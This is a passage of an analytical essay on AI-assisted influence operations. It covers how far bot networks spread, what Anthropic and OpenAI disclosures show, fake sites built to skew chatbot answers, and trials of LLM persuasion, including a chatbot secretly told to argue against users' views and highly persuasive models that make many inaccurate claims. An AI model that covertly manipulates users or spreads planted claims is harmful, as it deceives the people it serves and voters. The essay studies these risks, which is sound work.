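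The first of these has the least evidence. Neither Menczer nor Schroeder and colleagues give a follow rate for AI-run accounts, and fox8 and the Reddit experiment don't supply one. Schroeder and colleagues cite the SimSoM paper by Truong and colleagues for their claim that agents can infiltrate communities and win followers. But followers are an input to SimSoM, so it can show what happens after infiltration but not whether infiltration succeeds. Menczer's article says that fox8 gained "significant numbers of followers" and tricked the platform's recommendation algorithm into showing its posts more widely. The 2023 paper reports the average of 74 followers and measures replies and retweets, but not how many people saw the posts.

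Even so, language models may well make infiltration easier. The socialbots of 2011 gained friends by posting random quotations, and an account that can answer a question about last night's match should do better. Current models are also far more capable than those behind fox8 or the Zurich comments. A convincing test would have AI-run accounts and human-run or scripted ones approach similar people, then compare how many of those people follow each account and how many still do some weeks later.

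The damage from a given number of followers depends on the exposure share. If there were five fake accounts for every 100 authentic users, as in SimSoM, and 60 outside followers per fake account, as in fox8, the average user would follow three fakes and about 180 real accounts, so under 2 per cent of the accounts they follow would be fake. A language model could raise this percentage without making any single account more attractive, by letting an operator run more accounts for the same money. That works only if each additional account attracts its own followers and the operator can get the email addresses, phone numbers and anything else a platform requires, which a language model doesn't provide.

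SimSoM doesn't model agreement, so it can't simulate counterfeit consensus, but a simple calculation gives the argument about consensus some support. Suppose that people start to believe an idea is popular once three accounts they follow have endorsed it, and that follows are spread at random. In SimSoM's network, at an infiltration of 0.1 per cent, the average user follows 0.5 fake accounts, and only about 1 user in 70 follows three or more. At 1 per cent, the average user follows five fake accounts, and about seven users in eight follow at least three. A tenfold rise in infiltration therefore multiplies the number of users who could see a fake consensus by about 60. The quality score would fall only gradually over the same range.

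The number three is arbitrary, and people who see three accounts endorse something don't necessarily believe it. Those three would also compete with about 180 real accounts, some of which might disagree. In the naming-game experiment by Centola and colleagues, a minority of 21 per cent was too small to change a name that nobody cared about. However, an operator can create the appearance of agreement without any followers by filling the replies under a popular post. More than a third of fox8's tweets were replies. On Reddit, where people read whole threads, this may be the more natural method, and infiltration in the Indiana sense would be a poor measure of the risk.

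### What a fixed network leaves out

In both Indiana models, a follow lasts for the whole run. Users never unfollow a fake account, and platforms never remove one. That assumption is reasonable over a few days, but Schroeder and colleagues are concerned with swarms that stay in a community for a long time.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each account gains g new followers a day, that the platform removes a fraction r of the accounts each day, and that a fraction u of an account's followers leave each day. The operator replaces every removed account with a new one that starts from nothing. In the long run, the average number of followers per account settles at

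F = g / (r + u).

The bots in Freitas and colleagues' study gained about 1.3 followers a day, and Twitter suspended about 1.3 per cent of them a day. If nobody unfollows, F is about 100, or 1 per cent infiltration of a community of 10,000. If 1 per cent of followers leave each day (an invented figure), F falls to about 56. Steady growth is a simplification, because an account would eventually run out of people willing to follow it.

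The formula can be used to compare how three of the possible effects of AI would change F. Doubling the rate of new followers doubles F. Halving the removal rate also doubles F if nobody unfollows, but with the 1 per cent unfollowing rate it raises F only from 56 to 78. Longer survival therefore adds fewer followers if people get tired of the accounts. To reach the 1,000 followers per account behind SimSoM's worst results, an operator would have to improve on the 2015 bots about tenfold, through faster growth, longer survival or both.

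It is unclear whether language models will make bot accounts harder to detect. Schroeder and colleagues expect varied writing and irregular posting to defeat tools that look for accounts behaving too much alike. Menczer, whose laboratory builds such tools, thinks a shared goal will still leave traces in when accounts post, how they move through the network and how a story develops. The value of r on a given platform would show which prediction is right there, but only the platform can measure it.

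People would probably also become less trusting. If they suspect that any friendly stranger may be a bot, they will follow fewer strangers, and g will fall. Real people with new accounts would face the same suspicion. Schroeder and colleagues expect users and ranking algorithms to fall back on signs such as follower counts and verification badges, which would favour celebrities and any fake account that had built up a following before the change.

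The loss of trust may do harm that no measure of feed quality includes. Retraction Watch reported that after the Reddit experiment, Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads the same doubt. But in the simulations, a community would recover completely once its members had unfollowed every fake account.

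## The reach of documented operations

Investigators can rarely tell how much of an influence operation real people saw. The best measurement comes from Twitter in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. During that year's US presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. Their posts made up a tiny share of American users' feeds. Most of the AI-assisted operations that companies have since exposed also seem to have reached few people. The main exceptions got their material into established news outlets or provoked a response from officials.

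### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users with every post from the accounts those users followed in the eight months before the election, about 1.2 billion posts in total. The study used Twitter's published lists of state-backed accounts to find the posts from foreign operations, including those retweeted by other accounts. This method shows what could have appeared in a person's feed, which is more than anyone would have read.

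In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Over the full eight months, the Russian accounts supplied roughly 680,000 of the 1.2 billion posts, or 0.06 per cent. The rough estimate given earlier for SimSoM implies that fake accounts would fill the same share of feeds at an infiltration of about 0.01 per cent, the lowest level Truong and colleagues tested.

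Exposure was very uneven. One per cent of users received 70 per cent of the Russian posts, and 10 per cent received 98 per cent. In this sample, that works out at around 140 posts a day for each of the 15 most exposed people, and about ten posts in eight months for the average person in the least exposed 90 per cent. Eady and colleagues also estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post, but most of them would have had very few in their feeds.

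The accounts were just as unequal, with one per cent of them producing 89 per cent of the Russian posts in people's feeds. The number of accounts was therefore a poor guide to the operation's reach. Follower counts would have been misleading too, because most of the posts arrived through retweets by ordinary users. By election day, retweets made up 75 to 80 per cent of the exposure. In the SimSoM estimate, reposts account for only about half of exposure at low levels of infiltration.

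Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views more between April and October. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, or in how far apart they thought the candidates were. The central estimate for votes was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Donald Trump, whom the operation favoured, with a 90 per cent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The top of that range is close to Trump's 0.77-point winning margin in Wisconsin. But it applies to Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults, so the equivalent gain across the whole electorate would be less than 0.2 points.

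The study was observational. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, and most of them would have voted for Trump anyway, so the result can't show what the same posts would have done to undecided voters. The study also didn't cover Facebook, shared images and videos, or Russian hacking. Eady and colleagues suggest that the operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

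### Networks that started with no audience

In September 2026, Anthropic described nine influence operations that had used its AI model, Claude. It traced one to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The agency set up about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts that commented on their posts. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some from scratch and rewrote others from real news stories, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences.

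Most of the articles drew little visible response. Anthropic placed the network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale because it found the content on several platforms but no sign that it had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

Anthropic also put an operation with more accounts in Category Two. An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold access to a platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. The platform used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. Its dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official's account, but the same software let users order artificial views, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister.

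Other groups have automated more of the work. The Jerusalem Post (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into campaigns by state-backed groups in Iran and China and by two private Israeli firms. All of them used AI agents built on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. The agents opened accounts, filled them with false political information and coordinated their messages. This makes the campaigns closer than fox8 to Schroeder and colleagues' idea of an AI swarm.

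One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts and gave its agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement with other posts, and co-founder Maor Sellek said they were not very successful. Sellek calls the project defensive research, so he has a reason to play down its effect. Still, the failure of about nine in ten accounts shows that getting working accounts remains a problem even with capable agents.

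Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) came to a similar conclusion about a group of mostly Russian and Chinese operations in *Cheap Tricks*, a review for the social media analysis company Graphika. AI had helped the operations produce more content faster, but the content was often poor, with garbled text, stiff synthetic presenters and, on some fake news sites, AI prompts left in the published articles. Judging by engagement, few real users responded.

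However, an operation can reach many people even if few of them engage with it. Shadow Play, a pro-Chinese network of at least 30 YouTube channels, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy emphasise that it failed to attract genuine engagement, since some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. But many people watch videos without commenting, so Shadow Play had a large audience unless the operator bought most of the views. The review also notes that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, credited the Russian operation CopyCop with very high visibility even though its posts got minimal engagement.

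A small network can also win real followers. In August 2026, Meta removed 35 accounts linked to Iran, 31 of them on Instagram. The accounts posed as American activists, students and graphic designers and posted political memes, some made with AI. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the meme accounts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Meta described the network's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited". If most of these followers were real, shareable content probably helped attract them, a link between appeal and infiltration that the Indiana models leave out. The operators also asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate on content, but none agreed.

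### Operations that used an existing audience

Anthropic gave its highest rating, Category Four, to an operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary force Wagner founded in 2017. The station broadcast the material daily on FM, and Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried it. The operator also used Claude to manage the staff, with contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia and a scoring system that helped decide whom to dismiss.

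In another case, four people used Claude to produce content for Russian state media such as Sputnik and RT. A Telegram post matching some of that content had only about 2,000 views, but other material aired. Anthropic concluded that, across its nine cases, genuine reach was widest where state media distributed the content.

An operator can also reach the audiences of outlets it doesn't control. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations that did so. In the first, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, Russian operators ran a supposed Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented director named Mia Clark. They hired researchers in the region, who wrote most of what the centre published and apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

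The Dark Clark operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings, Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. During protests in Bolivia, they released a clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim. According to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, and it was the first campaign the company had reported that it considered high-impact.

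OpenAI's other case, Bogus Bylines, came from Iran and received a Category Four rating. Seven fake journalists offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of them. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

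Bogus Bylines therefore allows a comparison of two distribution methods within one operation. The same people used the same AI model to write about similar subjects, but the articles in real outlets could reach a much larger audience than the comments could. The size of the difference is uncertain because an outlet's followers don't all read every article, and Johnson notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions.

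### How far the pattern holds

Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases. The table adds three that OpenAI rated in 2026, including the International Burke Institute, the supposed expert community described earlier.

| Operation | Main means of distribution | Breakout category | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Latin America) | Fake think tank, fake leaks, news coverage | Five | OpenAI |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Articles in about a dozen real outlets | Four | OpenAI |
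| Radio Lengo Songo (Central African Republic) | Existing radio station, Telegram, local news outlets | Four | Anthropic |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Existing channels on Iranian platforms, including paid campaigns | Three | Anthropic |
| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three | Anthropic |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three | Anthropic |
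| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Own website, social media accounts and Telegram channels | Three (lower end) | OpenAI |
| LKM Company (France) | About 70 fake news sites and over 300 X accounts | Two | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two | Anthropic |
| Iranian opposition in exile | Own television, radio and social media channels | Two | Anthropic |
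| Kenyan political posts | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One | Anthropic |

Operations with access to real news outlets mostly have higher ratings than networks that built everything themselves. The simplest explanation is that a radio station or news site already has an audience, while a new account has to attract followers one at a time. Outlets may also lend credibility that an unknown account lacks.

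There are exceptions in both directions. The exile group, linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, had satellite television and shortwave radio but reached only Category Two. One person with no outlet ran the Bangladeshi operation, which reached Category Three because matching videos appeared on channels across several platforms. Anthropic found no evidence that the videos had spread to a wider audience.

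Part of the pattern comes from the scale itself, which gives a higher category to content that crosses into mainstream media. An operation that begins with a radio station therefore has an advantage in the ratings however many listeners the station has, and Anthropic gives no listener figures for Radio Lengo Songo. An official denial is also only indirect evidence of how many people heard a rumour, since it shows only that the government noticed it. The comparison within Bogus Bylines is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the ratings.

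It is also unclear how much AI contributed to this success. OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, found that its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. Dark Clark relied on local employees, and Bogus Bylines relied on editors who accepted its articles. Fluent writing may well have helped the fake journalists get published, but nobody has compared their acceptance rate with that of operators writing without AI.

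### Followers and fake accounts

None of these networks came close to having as many followers as the simulations would require across a whole platform. At 1 per cent infiltration in SimSoM, the average user follows five fake accounts, which would take 500 million follows on a platform with 100 million users. The Iran-linked meme network had 79,400 followers on Instagram. Even if each of them followed several of the network's accounts, the total would be at most about a thousandth of 500 million.

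The meme network's Instagram accounts averaged at least 2,500 followers each, compared with 1,000 in SimSoM's most damaging setting, but the network fell short because it had very few accounts. If each follower followed two of its accounts and 180 real ones, the exposure share would be about 1 per cent for those 79,400 people and zero for everyone else.

Accounts in influence operations probably make up a much smaller share of Facebook's users than the 5 per cent simulated in SimSoM. Meta's enforcement reports put fake accounts at around 3 to 5 per cent of Facebook's monthly users from 2018 to early 2025, but that figure includes spam and scam accounts, which probably far outnumber those in influence operations.

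Counting only influence accounts gives a much smaller number. Two Six Technologies, a company that tracks manipulation on X, found between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts each for China and Russia from 2024 to 2026. Even if X had only 300 million users, the combined maximum of 22,000 would be fewer than one account in 10,000. The share of inauthentic accounts in SimSoM is nearly 700 times as high. The company can count only the accounts it has identified, and other countries and private firms also run accounts, but the uncounted accounts would have to be extremely numerous to match SimSoM's share.

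Two Six Technologies also found no sign of mass account creation by AI agents. The Chinese and Russian accounts halved their posting over those years, and the company thinks their operators were probably using AI to improve quality. Graphika's review instead found a large volume of low-quality material. Both findings could be true if some operators use AI to write better posts and others use it to write more of them.

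### Small communities

An operation can be negligible across a platform and still fill the feeds of a small group. The 15 most exposed people in Eady and colleagues' sample had far more Russian posts in their feeds than the average participant.

Suppose the Malaysian platform had aimed all 1,000 of its accounts at 10,000 politically active people, and each account had won 200 followers among them. Each person would follow 20 fakes. If each also followed 180 real accounts, the exposure share would be 10 per cent. If the operator instead spread the same 200,000 follows over 20 million people, there would be one follow for every hundred users, and no platform-wide average would look unusual.

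There is no evidence that the Malaysian operation achieved this, and its Category Two rating suggests that it did not. But likes and views alone would not have ruled it out, because 10,000 people produce little engagement by a large platform's standards. An investigator looking for a saturated community would need to know who followed the accounts and what else those people saw. Eady and colleagues had that information, whereas the company reports give mostly totals.

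The same problem applies to whole countries. A radio station in Bangui could strongly influence politics in the Central African Republic while reaching too few people to register in any global comparison.

### Operations that nobody caught

All of these cases are operations that somebody detected. If successful operations are harder to detect, the published record will make failure look more common than it is. Suppose that ten out of 100 operations reach a large audience. If investigators catch 80 per cent of the failures but only 20 per cent of the successes, they will report 72 failures and two successes. The success rate will appear to be under 3 per cent when it is 10 per cent.

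AI companies also see only what people do with the companies' own models, so they can miss operations that use a downloaded model on private computers, as the agent-run campaigns did. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they aren't a random sample even of the misuse it found.

Early detection can also lower an operation's recorded reach. A social media company usually finds an operation once its posts are circulating, but an AI company may find it while the operators are still writing. Anthropic stopped the LKM network before it could build a real audience. The low rating therefore reflects the results by then of a network which might have achieved more with another year.

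Some selection works the other way, because a post that millions of people see is more likely to attract journalists, fact-checkers and rival politicians. Dark Clark's fake recordings drew that kind of attention. The disclosed cases can't show which bias is larger.

This also makes it hard to know whether operations are becoming more effective. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 scored above Category Two. The Category Four and Five ratings of October 2026 could be the start of a trend, but they are only two cases, and OpenAI may have become better at finding such operations.

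The 2016 study is less vulnerable to this problem because it began with a sample of users and measured everything in their feeds. It still relied on Twitter to identify the Russian accounts, but even if Twitter had missed half of the exposure, the true figure in the last month would have been 8 posts a day, compared with 141 from news media and politicians.

### Counts that operators can fake

Follower and view counts are easy to inflate. One operation that OpenAI exposed had an X account called Focus Lens News with 17,000 followers. The account was created in 2014 under another name, posted for three days, and then posted nothing until mid-2024. This pattern is typical of accounts that operators have taken over, so the followers may have had nothing to do with the operation's content. Any high number from an operator's own dashboard is open to similar doubt, given the artificial views in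 the Malaysian case.

Faking nearly always inflates counts, so there is good reason to distrust Shadow Play's 120 million views or the meme network's 79,400 followers. But it can't explain why so many other operations show hardly any engagement. The low figures are more reliable measures of engagement than the high ones, even if they miss people who saw a post without reacting.

### Writing for chatbots

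Some operators now seem to be writing for AI systems as well as people. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which posed as an American think tank but was created by a marketing firm employed by Israel's government. The institute published over 100 unsigned reports in about a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, October 2026) reports on a network of fake local news sites covering 14 American states. Researchers believe the network is meant to make chatbots favour certain candidates.

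Fake sites could affect chatbots' answers in two ways. AI companies train their models on web pages, so a claim that appears on enough pages might influence what a later model says. Many chatbots also search the web while answering a question and can pick up a page published the day before. The second route is faster and should work best on subjects with little other coverage. A fake site about a presidential candidate would have to compete with thousands of articles, but one about a candidate for county office might be one of only three or four sources.

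This possibility means that some of the operations that seemed to fail may have had more effect than their readership suggests. LKM designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings, so the 8,913 articles may have been useful to its clients even if few people visited the sites. A chatbot could also use a page that no person has read to answer a thousand voters' questions. Likes, views and follower counts would not measure this kind of reach, and neither would the Indiana models, which include only messages that pass from one account to another.

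So far, these cases are evidence only of attempts to influence chatbots' answers. Developers filter their training data, and search tools rank some sources above others, so a chatbot may never use the pages. Outsiders could test for an effect by asking chatbots about the targeted races and checking whether the answers repeat claims found only on the fake sites. Measuring reach would be harder, because only the chatbot companies know how many people asked the same questions and what answers they received.

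## What persuasion experiments show

Companies that report on influence operations count views, followers and news coverage, but not how many people changed their minds. Randomised trials measure changes in opinion, at least among people who received a message. In trials with recent models, a conversation of about ten minutes moves people's views on a political issue by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, more than a short written message does. When people used a chatbot for their own purposes and it worked similar arguments into their conversations, the effect was about a tenth as large.

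### How a trial works

Researchers usually recruit people online and ask how much they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign each person to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group reads a message or talks with a chatbot that argues for the statement. The control group gets no message, or talks with a chatbot about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

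Suppose both groups start at 50, and the treatment group ends at 62 and the control group at 53. The treatment group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 3 without anyone trying to persuade it, so the effect is 9 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the researcher can attribute the 9 points to the message. The 2016 study of Russian posts on Twitter had no random assignment, so it could not isolate the posts' effect in this way.

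An average shift of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9, or that 18 per cent of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Some trials instead report the share of people who support a policy. An effect of 9 percentage points then means that nine more people in every hundred support it, which is different from a 9-point shift in the average rating.

### Model size and single messages

The claim that bigger models bring diminishing returns in persuasion comes from *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), published in PNAS in 2025. The researchers had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues. They then asked 25,982 American adults for their opinions, some after reading a message of about 150 to 250 words written by a model or a person.

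A message from a model of average size, with about 38 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in parameters, whether from 1 billion to 10 billion or from 30 billion to 300 billion, added about 2.9 points.

Even that line may overstate how persuasive the largest models are. It puts a model with 300 billion parameters nearly 5 points ahead of one with 7 billion, but the two leading commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

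Hackenburg and colleagues think small models were less persuasive mainly because some of their messages were incoherent, off topic or on the wrong side. Once the researchers adjusted for these failures, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The leading models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, so making them bigger could not help in this way. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they studied only single messages from models not trained to persuade.

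### The *Levers* study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants had to stay for two exchanges to be paid and could continue for up to ten. On average, they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

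The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions. The table shows how many points each change added to the effect, on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Effect before the change | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 (projected) |
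| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Conversation produced one of the larger gains in persuasion. It also took longer and gave people more to read than the 200-word message, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the back-and-forth itself.

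Size again mattered less than one might expect. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. That difference in post-training changed the persuasive effect by more than the 3.2 points projected for a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers also did their own post-training. They trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough for an operator to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, similar to the older GPT-4o.

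Personal information added less than half a point, in line with the Reddit experiment. Checkable claims mattered much more. Across the study's eight persuasion strategies, the average effect rose by about 0.3 points for each additional claim the models made. Two methods that human campaigners use, deep canvassing (long, sympathetic conversations) and reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

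Many of those factual claims were wrong. The researchers used another model to check 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent as accurate, but the share was lower when the models were more persuasive. With the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when the instructions asked for facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

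The errors don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which co-ran the study, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker claims. An operator who cares only about persuading people has no reason to prevent this.

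About 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a separate trial in three countries in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences, and part of the shift lasted more than a month.

### Newer models against advertisements and experts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In August 2025, a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds increased the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four AI models increased it by an average of 20.3 points. An earlier trial by the same group, with older models, had found no clear difference between chatbots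 and advertisements.

In November 2025 they tested newer models on immigration and the minimum wage, with each model arguing against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of supporters by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error on these averages overlap, but the models ranked in the same order on both issues.

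The fact-based instructions from the *Levers* study did not work for every model. They raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect slightly, from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in August. Findings about how to make models persuasive can thus become outdated when new models are released.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with ordinary participants, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Ordinary participants moved their partners by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13. Coaching with a tool that showed the debaters what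 the AI would have said raised their effect only to 9.7 points, an improvement that could have been chance.

When the AI models had to match the debaters' reply length and speed, they lost this advantage and did no better than the coached debaters. The models normally sent 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters sent 54 words after about 95 seconds.

This limit matters for influence operations because a fake account that answers instantly with 300 words will not pass as human for long. On a platform with short posts, a disguised model may be about as persuasive as a very good human debater, and the operator's advantage would come from running thousands of them. Long replies are more normal on a forum such as Change My View, so a disguised model would lose less of its persuasiveness there.

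The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. To affect an election, an operation would have to reach people shortly before it or contact them repeatedly.

### From opinions to actions

People can agree with an argument without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as voting reform and child poverty, under their own names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

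The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but was the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others raised signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

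Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two kinds of effect, but they compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions in one experiment and eight strategies in the other. With 15 points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5. The finding that supporters are the ones who act is more useful. An operation that mobilises its own side could affect a vote or a protest without changing any opinions, and a trial that measured only opinions would miss that effect.

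### Receiving and accepting

All of these trials begin after a person has agreed to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves out half of the process. Following the political scientist John Zaller, the paper divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter receives a message and then accepts it. Survey trials measure only acceptance, because they ensure that every participant receives the message.

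Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in a trial on immigration that compared a three-minute video of a teacher with a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each raised support for in-state tuition by about 13 percentage points at first, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then estimated the cost of getting people to receive each kind of message.

For the video, they used a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view. They assumed that a real YouTube advertisement would have 1 per cent of the effect measured in the survey, because viewers at home pay less attention. One per cent of 5 percentage points is 0.05 points, or one person persuaded per 2,000 views. At 5 cents a view, persuading one person costs $100.

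For the chatbot, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with it. The advertisements cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including 5 cents of computing. If 5 per cent of these people changed their minds, as in the survey, each persuaded person cost $74. Offering people a dollar to talk lowered that to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, which supplies paid survey participants, lowered it to $48.

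The chatbot looks cheaper only because of an uneven assumption. Chen and colleagues counted 1 per cent of the advertisement's survey effect but all of the chatbot's. They acknowledge both choices and describe the first as conservative. The 1 per cent was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they consulted. The median answer was 14 per cent, which would lower the advertisement's cost to about $7 per person. The advertisement becomes cheaper than every chatbot method if it keeps just over 2 per cent of its survey effect.

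Their evidence about reception is stronger because it comes from a real attempt to find an audience. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 73 (under 1 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw the invitation and responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would have such a conversation. If those conversations had the full effect measured in the survey, they would persuade 57,000 people. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, so an operator would soon run out of people there.

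These costs apply to a campaign that openly invites people to talk with a chatbot. An operator of fake accounts can start conversations without advertising, by replying to people who are already discussing the subject. The operator instead pays to create accounts and keep them from being removed. Chen and colleagues did not study those costs, but they mention that flooding social media with AI content might be cheaper.

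### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both steps in one experiment. They built a chatbot service on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds, as in a normal survey trial.

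Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Converted from five-point answer scales to 100-point scales, those effects are about 1 point and 12 points. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, while the effect of the open conversation is close to what the debater trial found for AI.

The covert argument often failed to reach people. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. To create more openings, the researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for all users. Even so, 40 per cent of the covert group never saw a mention, and the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. The researchers had chosen basic income because it relates to everyday questions about money and work. By comparison,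 abortion came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations.

But poor reception explains only part of the tenfold gap. The covert instructions raised the share of users who received at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If the instructions could have changed only those users' minds, the effect on them was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. That is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so a weaker effect on the users who received the arguments accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

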